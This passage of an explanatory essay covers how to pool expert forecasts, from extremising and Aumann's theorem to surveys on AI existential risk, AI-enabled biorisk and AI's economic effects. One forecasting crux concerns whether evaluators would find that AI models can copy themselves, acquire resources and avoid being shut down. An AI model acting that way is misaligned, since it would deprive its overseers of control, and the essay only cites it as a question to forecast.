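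### The same two forecasts with three right answers

Suppose the prior is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and two well-calibrated experts both say 50 percent. Each must have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. To combine them, the listener should count the shared evidence once and each expert's private evidence separately:

combined odds = prior odds × shared ratio × first private ratio × second private ratio

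| Shared evidence | Private evidence of each expert | Combined odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ratio of 9 | none | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| ratio of 3 | ratio of 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| none | ratio of 9 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

You cannot tell from the forecasts alone whether the forecasters saw the same evidence, as with the five experts who might all have used the same textbook. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a coin picked at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Two forecasters each see a flip of the coin land heads, so each should give a 2/3 probability that it is two-headed. The combined probability should still be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw separate flips.

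### Extremising

Forecasters who each hold only part of the evidence are right to be cautious, but the group may have enough evidence to be more confident. Analysts therefore often extremise the average forecast by moving it away from 50 percent, towards whichever of 0 or 100 percent is nearer. Before Satopää and colleagues' paper, they mostly chose how far to move it by trial and error on past questions.

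Satopää and colleagues derive it from a model of who knows what. They imagine all the relevant information as a large number of small pieces, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the total comes out positive. Each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pieces, and any two of them have a fraction λ of what they see in common. The analyst converts the probabilities to positions on a bell curve, averages those positions, and multiplies the result by

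γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

Suppose two forecasters each see 30 percent of the information and both say 70 percent. If they saw the same information, the factor is 1 and the combined forecast stays at 70 percent. If half of what each saw overlapped, the factor is 1.44 and the combined forecast is 77 percent. If nothing overlapped, the factor is 2.65 and the combined forecast is 92 percent.

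Satopää and colleagues estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single question by relying on two tendencies. Better-informed forecasters move further from 50 percent, and forecasters who share information give similar numbers. The second tendency is an imperfect guide to shared information, because two people can also give the same number after seeing different evidence, as in the coin example.

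Satopää and colleagues tried the method on 44 superforecasters who answered questions about 123 possible events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The average probability had a Brier score of 0.132, the average on the odds scale 0.128, and the new method 0.123. They present this as a demonstration, and the gain is small. They also report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, which they attribute to team members being well informed and having already shared most of what they know.

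The model starts from a prior of 50 percent, which matters when an event is rare. If the prior is 10 percent and two experts with separate evidence both say 30 percent, a listener should put the probability at 62 percent. Ordinary extremising moves the experts' average away from 50 percent, so it would give a figure below 30. The listener should instead move the average away from the prior.

### What remains after discussion

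Suppose the two experts who said 50 percent share evidence with a ratio of 3, and each has private evidence with a ratio of 3. If they tell each other everything, both will move to 75 percent. A listener who then extremised their average would count the private evidence twice.

Now suppose he can explain his private evidence but she can't explain hers. After the discussion he is still at 50 percent and she is at 75. At least three things could have produced that gap.

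| Why she says 75% and he says 50% | Best combined answer |
|---|---|
| She has recognised something real, with a ratio of 3, that she can't describe | 75% |
| She started from a prior of 25% and he started from 10% | 75% or 50%, depending on whose prior is right |
| She has overrated the evidence, treating a ratio of 9 as 27 | 50% |

An ordinary average gives 62.5 percent, which is right under none of these explanations. If the listener thinks that 40 percent of such gaps come from real residual information and 60 percent from error, her estimate should be 60 percent (0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50).

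The listener can investigate two of the explanations directly. She can ask both experts what they would have said before seeing any evidence, and check their priors against records of similar cases. She can also ask how strong they think each piece of shared evidence is. If the experts agree on all of this and one still says 75, the difference must come from something that expert has not put into words. The listener can judge whether it justifies a ratio of 3 only from that expert's record in earlier cases where the expert kept to a judgement that the stated reasons did not support.

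### Why ideal reasoners would agree

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, ideally rational people cannot "agree to disagree". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives these conditions as identical priors and common knowledge of each person's current probability and rationality. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

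To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that she says 60 percent. Then she would say 60 percent in every possibility consistent with their common knowledge. The probability given the common knowledge alone is an average of those answers, so it is also 60 percent. The same argument shows that this probability equals his number. Since they share a prior, it has only one value, so their numbers must match.

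John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how such people could reach agreement by taking turns to announce their probabilities. Suppose a dealer draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and the claim is that it is a 3 or a 4. Nora learns only which of three groups contains the card: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tom also learns only which group contains it, but his groups are 1–4, 5–8 and 9 alone. Each knows the other's groups. The card is a 1.

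1. Nora says one third. Tom can now rule out 7, 8 and 9.
2. Tom says one half. Nora can tell that his card is in 1–4, because with a 5 or 6 he would have said zero.
3. Nora says one third again. If her card were in 4–6, she would now know it was the 4, so Tom can rule that out.
4. Tom says one third.

Nora changed Tom's mind by repeating her number, though neither of them mentioned any evidence. The lead analyst on Abbottabad could have had a similar effect by repeating his estimate of 95 percent after the red team's objections. But his listeners would have needed to know that he would have lowered it if his grounds had been weaker.

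People can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 50 percent, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. They would keep agreeing on 50 percent, although telling each other "heads" or "tails" would settle the question.

Most of these assumptions fail for real experts. *The Unilateralist's Curse* considers identical priors especially doubtful, and adds that honest probabilities can be as hard to share as the data behind them. Nora and Tom also each knew exactly what the other might have seen, whereas a president cannot list the experiences that would have led an analyst to say 95. So when experts go on disagreeing, a listener can infer from Aumann's theorem that some assumption has failed, but not which one.

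### Delphi and open discussion

Open discussion lets experts question each other's reasons, but they may spend most of the time on what they all already know. Suppose each member of a group of five has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact known to all five then has an 83 percent chance of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact only one member knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave the members of student groups different facts about candidates for student president. The groups often missed the best candidate because they did not bring together the facts that favoured him. People may also defer to a senior colleague without being persuaded.

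The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, replaces meetings with rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Experts answer alone, receive a summary of everyone's answers and often their reasons, and answer again. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of 272 AI risk specialists that used this method. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary discussion groups, though few studies had compared the two.

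Anonymity removes the pressure of status, but an expert who sees in the summary that the median is far from her answer may still move towards it, even if she has evidence that nobody else has. If the summary contains only numbers, the rounds resemble Nora and Tom's exchange, except that the participants don't know what the others could have seen. A Delphi organiser should therefore collect reasons as well as numbers and keep the first-round answers. Those are the only answers the experts gave before they influenced each other, so they are the best guide to how much separate evidence the group had.

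### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive form of discussion, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

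Eleven "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) debated eleven "concerned" participants (AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI). The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued online, and held video calls in which each summarised the other's views.

| | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
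|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% |
| End | 0.12% | 20% |

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, soon after GPT-4's release.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. From about 250 ideas, the organisers selected a few dozen for forecasting. The crux that most reduced the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

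Rosenberg and colleagues work through this crux for one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points and a no would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two chances of a yes with a logarithmic pool, which gives 22 percent. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (They report 21.48, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

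Even that one-point drop comes from pooling Yael's and Blake's probabilities of a yes, and the crux can narrow the expected gap only because those probabilities differ. Good forecasters can't predict the direction of their own revisions, so on Yael's probabilities the expected gap stays at 22.7. On Blake's it falls to 20.9, because he thinks a no is more likely than Yael does, and a no would move Yael towards him.

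The same rule limits how much the skeptics can expect to change their forecasts. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent cannot consistently give more than a 10 percent chance that it will later be 1 percent or above. The participants therefore failed to find a powerful crux partly because they were so far apart and so confident. The organisers note in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that if one question could do much to settle such a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

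### Why the two sides hardly moved

Misunderstanding explains little of the result. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the list the other side gave. This is a modest test, since someone can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that deeper understanding may take longer.

The choice of participants explains more. The organisers picked skeptics who had given AI extinction less than a 1 percent chance in the earlier tournament, so they had already heard some of the arguments and stayed unconvinced. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that failing to persuade such people is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics replied that their refusal to change their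 minds after many more hours is still some evidence. It is, but it doesn't show how a typical superforecaster would have responded.

Adversarial collaborations also often produce only limited convergence. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

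Part of the gap may come from definitions, and averaging probabilities makes no sense if people have different events in mind. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates definitional premises from factual, causal and moral ones. One commenter thought the institute's definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, because AI could take control while the economy grew and many people survived. The organisers had also asked about a broader outcome, the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The disagreement was still large, with a median of 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the skeptics.

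The two groups disagreed more about timing than about the total risk. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 88 and 90 percent. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. But the concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Despite the similar totals, the groups may also have disagreed about which of the bad outcomes would happen.

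Much of the remaining disagreement is consistent with different priors. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each group could accept the other's facts and still think its own comparison was the relevant one.

Either side might also have had residual information, such as a researcher's sense of how AI systems behave or a superforecaster's sense of how often dramatic predictions fail. The organisers asked participants what they would think if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6 percent, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs. One explained that these researchers thought so differently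 from him that, since they had not convinced him now, they might not sway him by changing their minds. Yet if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more, the skeptics' median estimate would rise to 1 percent. The skeptics treated other superforecasters' verdicts as evidence, but gave alignment researchers' verdicts no weight beyond the arguments for them.

None of this tells an outsider which group to believe, and the choice of pooling method matters more than anything the groups learned from each other. The final medians were 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics. Their linear pool is 10 percent, which suits someone who thinks one side is right but can't tell which. Their logarithmic pool is 1.7 percent. If the outsider instead treats the medians as well-calibrated opinions based on separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives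 0.3 percent with a prior of 10 percent, 3 percent with a prior of 1 percent, and 23 percent with a prior of 0.1 percent. A higher prior lowers the result because it makes the skeptics' median stronger evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group's median weaker evidence for it. The Bayesian result therefore depends heavily on the prior, which the two groups also seem to disagree about.

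## Dividing a forecast between domain experts and AI researchers

When a virologist and an AI researcher both estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, each has to guess about the other's field. Averaging their estimates gives those guesses as much weight as their expertise. The alternative is to ask each of them mainly about their own field.

Let C be the event that AI reaches some defined capability by a certain date, and let O be the outcome. Then

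P(O) = P(C) × P(O | C) + P(not C) × P(O | not C)

Any one person's probabilities should satisfy this equation. To divide a forecast, the listener fills in the equation with P(C) mainly from AI researchers and the two conditional forecasts, P(O | C) and P(O | not C), mainly from domain experts. The table shows the effect with invented numbers.

| | Chance of the capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
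|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.33% |
| AI researcher | 60% | 6% | 0.2% | 3.68% |
| Average of their overall answers | | | | 2.0% |
| Researcher's first number, virologist's other two | 60% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.98% |

If each is right about their own field, the correct answer is 0.98 percent and the average is twice as high. The listener can still take both people into account on each part. If each gets three-quarters of the weight on their own part, the chance of the capability is 47.5 percent, the risk with it is about 2.6 percent, and the overall risk is 1.35 percent.

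Averaging each part separately changes the result even for a listener who trusts both people equally. The averages are 35 percent for the capability and 3.75 percent for the risk with it, which give an overall risk of 1.44 percent, compared with 2.0 percent from averaging the two overall answers. Averaging the overall answers gives the researcher extra influence because the researcher's numbers are higher for both parts and are multiplied before the averaging.

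Dividing the question works better than averaging the overall answers if each group is more accurate than the other on its own part and the outcome depends on the capability. If the virologist thought the risk was much the same with or without the capability, the researcher's number would hardly affect the result. If one group is better at both parts, a listener should use that group's overall answer. It is not always obvious which group is better at a part. In the laboratory trial, virologists probably did worse than superforecasters at predicting what beginners would achieve, even though the question had seemed to fall within virologists' expertise.

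### A survey about epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected conditional forecasts of this kind from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The researchers asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

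The experts then had to assume that a language model, tested in early 2026, would match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. On that assumption, their median forecast rose to 1.5 percent, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants did not expect any model to reach that score until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

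The participants were wrong by at least five years about a question that the method would have given to AI researchers. Their conditional forecasts could still be sound. Suppose a listener had wanted to combine these forecasts with an AI researcher's before anyone had tested o3. If the researcher gave the capability a 60 percent chance, the sum would be

0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.02%

and if the researcher gave it 20 percent,

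0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.54%

Both sums wrongly use 0.3 percent as the experts' estimate of the risk without the capability. That figure is their overall estimate, which already includes whatever chance they gave to the capability, so their estimate without it must be lower. If they gave the capability a 10 percent chance, for example, their estimate without it would be (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5)/0.9, or about 0.17 percent.

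| Experts' own chance of the capability | Their implied risk without it | Combined risk if the AI researcher says 60% | Combined risk if the AI researcher says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 1.02% | 0.54% |
| 5% | 0.24% | 0.99% | 0.49% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 0.97% | 0.43% |
| 20% | 0% | 0.90% | 0.30% |

The experts could not have given the capability more than a 20 percent chance without contradicting themselves, because their overall risk would then have exceeded 0.3 percent even with no other source of danger. The figures are medians of many people's answers, so they need not fit the equation exactly. The correction is small when the capability is likely, but it cuts the result in the bottom right of the table by almost half. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking directly for the risk without the capability.

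Now that a model has reached the score, P(C) is 100 percent, and anyone who takes the conditional forecast literally should put the risk at 1.5 percent. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after August 2025, the median was again 0.3 percent, even before the panel learned the result of the laboratory trial. Their survey asked about a broader outcome, which should be more likely because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

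The second panel may have been less worried than the first to begin with, or may not have heard about o3. A high test score may also have seemed more alarming in advance than it did once models had achieved it and no epidemic had followed. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the same people for a conditional forecast and then asking them again after the condition had come true.

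The two panels agreed more closely when the condition was about what people could do. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a demanding virus task. In the second, the median forecaster put it at 1.3 percent if half the participants in a repeat of the trial completed its core tasks. The tasks were different, so the match may be partly luck.

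The first survey also asked how precautions would change the risk. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the experts' estimate fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent. Policy specialists are better placed than virologists or AI researchers to judge whether governments and companies will adopt these measures, so the formula can include a separate term for their forecast. If they put the chance of adoption at 50 percent, the risk given the capability would be halfway between the two figures, at about 0.8 percent.

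### A survey about economic growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked every group for both parts of the forecast. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They mostly combine the results for the company and policy people under the label "AI experts".

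The participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone was using it. They estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast American economic growth under it. The economists answered as follows.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
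| Moderate | Nearly all such jobs that take five days, and driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Multiplying each growth forecast by its scenario's probability and adding the results gives 2.5 percent, which is also what the median economist forecast without assuming any scenario. If a listener kept the economists' growth forecasts but used the probabilities of an AI researcher who gave the rapid scenario 50 percent, the moderate one 40 and the slow one 10, the result would rise only to 2.9 percent.

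The AI experts in the survey were far less confident than that. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a 5 to 20 percent chance, and the middle half of the economists gave it 7 to 20 percent. The two groups differed more about how rapid progress would affect growth, especially by the late 2040s.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
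|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues also examined why economists' forecasts differ. They fitted a probability curve to each economist's answers, pooled the curves, and divided the variance of the pooled curve (its average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

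| Source of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

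Disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for more than 50 times as much of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 as disagreement about its capabilities. Most of the variance, though, comes from each economist being very unsure rather than from disagreement between them.

Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, despite the 0.3 percent figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 6.7 to 20 percent would raise an economist's growth forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario itself varied more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

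The calculation also understates disagreement about capabilities, because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. If two economists disagreed only about which of those was more likely, they would appear to disagree about effects. This probably matters little, since economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

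Karger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the economist Tom Cunningham, whom they quote as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares published forecasts and sets out the assumptions behind each. Daron Acemoglu's is among the lowest, at an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. On these automated tasks, which make up 4.6 percent of all tasks, he expects an average saving of 27 percent on labour costs.

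Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, by contrast, model an economy in which machines can do every task within 20 years and growth reaches about 18 percent a year. A model from Epoch AI produces growth of 30 percent a year, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not expect such growth over the next ten years. If Acemoglu assumed that AI could do everything, his forecast would presumably be far higher too. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its account of the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek with the question of which jobs AI can automate.

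The two findings can both be true because they concern different forecasts. The published models assume automation of anywhere from one task in twenty to all tasks. The survey gave all respondents the same three scenarios, and even in the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most but not all tasks.

Automating all of the work could have a much larger effect than automating most of it. Suppose making a product takes ten hours of work and AI does nine of them instantly and for free. The same workers can then make at most ten times as many products, because each product still needs an hour of human work. If AI does the tenth hour as well, that limit disappears. Part of the gap between the economists' 3.5 percent and Korinek and Suh's 18 percent may therefore be a disagreement about capabilities that the survey's scenarios could not reveal.

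The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* treats the pace of AI progress and the importance of barriers to adoption as a single dispute. That may describe the public argument accurately, but anyone who wants to use both kinds of expert has to separate the two questions.

### The radiologists who kept their jobs

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a famous forecast in 2016 that combined the two parts. He said people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could.

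Ten years have now passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 radiology training places. The New York Times reported that spring that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

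His forecast about the technology was partly right, since the algorithms in the chest X-ray study were about as accurate overall as the radiologists. But a collapsed lung is only one of many things a radiologist looks for.

The conclusion about training also required a forecast of how much work radiologists would have left if software could read scans. A radiologist could have told him that the job also includes advising other doctors, performing procedures and taking responsibility for the diagnosis. A health economist might have added that when scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them.

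This is one forecast, and people remember it because it failed. It shows that someone can be an authority on the first part of the formula without having special knowledge of the second. It doesn't show that radiologists would have forecast their own employment well, since nobody seems to have recorded their predictions at the time.

### Agreeing on what the capability is

The formula works only if both groups have the same capability in mind. A small pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the difficulty. It asked eight people with experience forecasting or researching AI, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median answer was 20 percent in the AI group and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

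The groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5 and 18 percent, once they assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. But they still disagreed widely about how such an acceleration would affect the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The AI forecasters' median was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

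The two groups' written explanations show that they were partly answering different questions. The AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about that. METR had defined the acceleration in detail, in terms of how much extra computing power would produce the same improvement. Neither group was made up of energy specialists, so under the method the question about energy use should go to people who know how long it takes to build power stations.

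Karger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine different mixtures of mental and physical ability, or one may imagine AI that barely fits the description while the other imagines AI that far exceeds it. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

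A test score is easier to define, but a model can reach it without having the ability that the domain expert's estimate assumes. Suppose an AI researcher gives a 60 percent chance that a model will reach the score in the epidemic survey, while the virologist's 1.5 percent assumes a model that is as useful to a beginner as a top virologist would be. The listener would be multiplying the probability of one event by the risk from another. If a model that reaches the score has only a 50 percent chance of being that useful, the formula should use 30 percent instead of 60, and the simple sum falls from 1.02 to 0.66 percent.

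The laboratory trial suggests that this gap is real. It began only months after o3 reached the score, and it found no significant benefit from the leading models of the time. Organisers could therefore add to the formula the probability that a model with a given score gives people real help. Neither AI researchers nor virologists are obvious authorities on this, so the best evidence will probably come from more trials.

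### Forecasts that nobody can score

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, which implies an 86 percent chance that their most interesting forecasts, the ones conditional on that scenario, can never be scored. Strictly, the 14 percent is the chance that a panel of experts would choose the rapid description as the best match. This could be confused with the chance that the scenario happens, a confusion that also caused trouble in the institute's monthly survey.

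Even when a forecast's condition comes true, the outcome may be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Two virologists might agree that the capability has arrived, but one might put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent and the other at 1.5 percent. A year without an epidemic would then favour the first by a likelihood ratio of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01. It would take about 190 such years to reach a ratio of 10.

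Forecasters can be scored sooner on the steps between a capability and its effects than on the effects themselves. The economists also forecast what share of working hours would involve generative AI in 2030, compared with an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024. Their median forecasts were 8 percent under slow progress, 13 percent under moderate progress and 24 percent under rapid progress. The actual share will be known long before the growth rate of the 2040s, and it will help test whether economists understand how quickly companies adopt a new technology.

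### Private results and interests

An employee of an AI company may know how a model performs months before the public does, which makes her a database expert. If her employer forbids her to give her reasons, her verdict could contain much residual information without any tacit knowledge. A listener who starts at 20 percent and adopts her estimate of 60 percent is treating her answer as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.

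Outsiders can eventually check whether she deserves that much weight, because companies publish many of these results when they release a model. Somebody could collect forecasts from employees and outsiders before each release and compare their accuracy. The employees' advantage would probably shrink quickly in longer-range forecasts, since the models of 2035 have no test results yet. An employee chosen at random may also know little that is secret. Karger and colleagues sampled research and engineering staff from AI companies, most of whom may never have seen an unreleased model's full results.

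The same employee has incentives to distort her answers. Her shares may be worth more if investors believe that AI is about to become very powerful, which could raise her estimate of P(C). Her company may also want to avoid regulation, which could lower her estimate of the harm if the capability arrives. The two distortions could partly cancel in her overall answer, producing a moderate number that gives a listener no reason to suspect either one.

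Domain experts also have interests that may bias their forecasts. A biosecurity researcher may find it easier to raise money if an epidemic looks likely, and a virologist may fear new restrictions on laboratory work. A radiologist clearly has an interest in saying that software cannot replace her. In the epidemic survey, some experts came from biosecurity think tanks or from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so people who already took the risk seriously were probably over-represented.

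Dividing the forecast lets a listener see which part each of these interests affects, though it doesn't remove them. The listener can then give more weight to people who speak against their own interest. A radiologist's statement that software could do most of her work is stronger evidence than the same statement from a company that sells the software, because she would be less likely to say it if it were false.

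### Obstacles that experts sense but do not explain

Domain experts often expect a new capability to have smaller effects than AI researchers do, because they know how many obstacles can limit those effects. The economists in the 2026 survey wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers had each taken decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Anyone can examine these reasons because the economists stated them.

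The delay between a technological breakthrough and its economic effects explains the economists' growth forecast for the late 2020s better than their forecast for the late 2040s. A Goldman Sachs forecast that Cunningham summarises assumes that a productivity boom starts about 20 years after a breakthrough. If AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, much of that delay would be over by the late 2040s, but the economists' median growth forecast rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. They do expect fewer people to be working by then, which would slow growth, but part of their caution seems to rest on a general sense that economies do not change that fast.

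That sense may be knowledge, since economists have studied many technologies that people expected to transform growth and may have learned to recognise a kind of friction they can't specify in advance. It may also be habit, since growth in rich countries has stayed within a narrow range for most of their careers. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may also have stayed too close to the historical figures the survey displayed beside each question.

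A listener can look for signs of which it is by checking whether the expert's forecast changes with the assumption she is given. An economist who predicted 2.5 percent growth regardless of what AI could do would be ignoring the question. The surveyed economists did change their forecasts, but by only 1.3 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios. The listener can also ask the expert to suppose that one of the obstacles she listed, such as the shortage of electricity, is gone. If her forecast stays the same after each obstacle is removed in turn, those obstacles were not the reason for it.

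The best evidence would come from fields where the capability already exists. A sense of practical obstacles would have helped a forecaster predict what happened to radiologists' jobs, but the virologists in the laboratory trial saw too few obstacles. Researchers could collect many such cases, from translation to programming, and ask specialists in each field to predict what the next model will change within a year. If the specialists' unexplained doubts improved predictions based on their stated reasons, those doubts would deserve weight in the second half of the formula.
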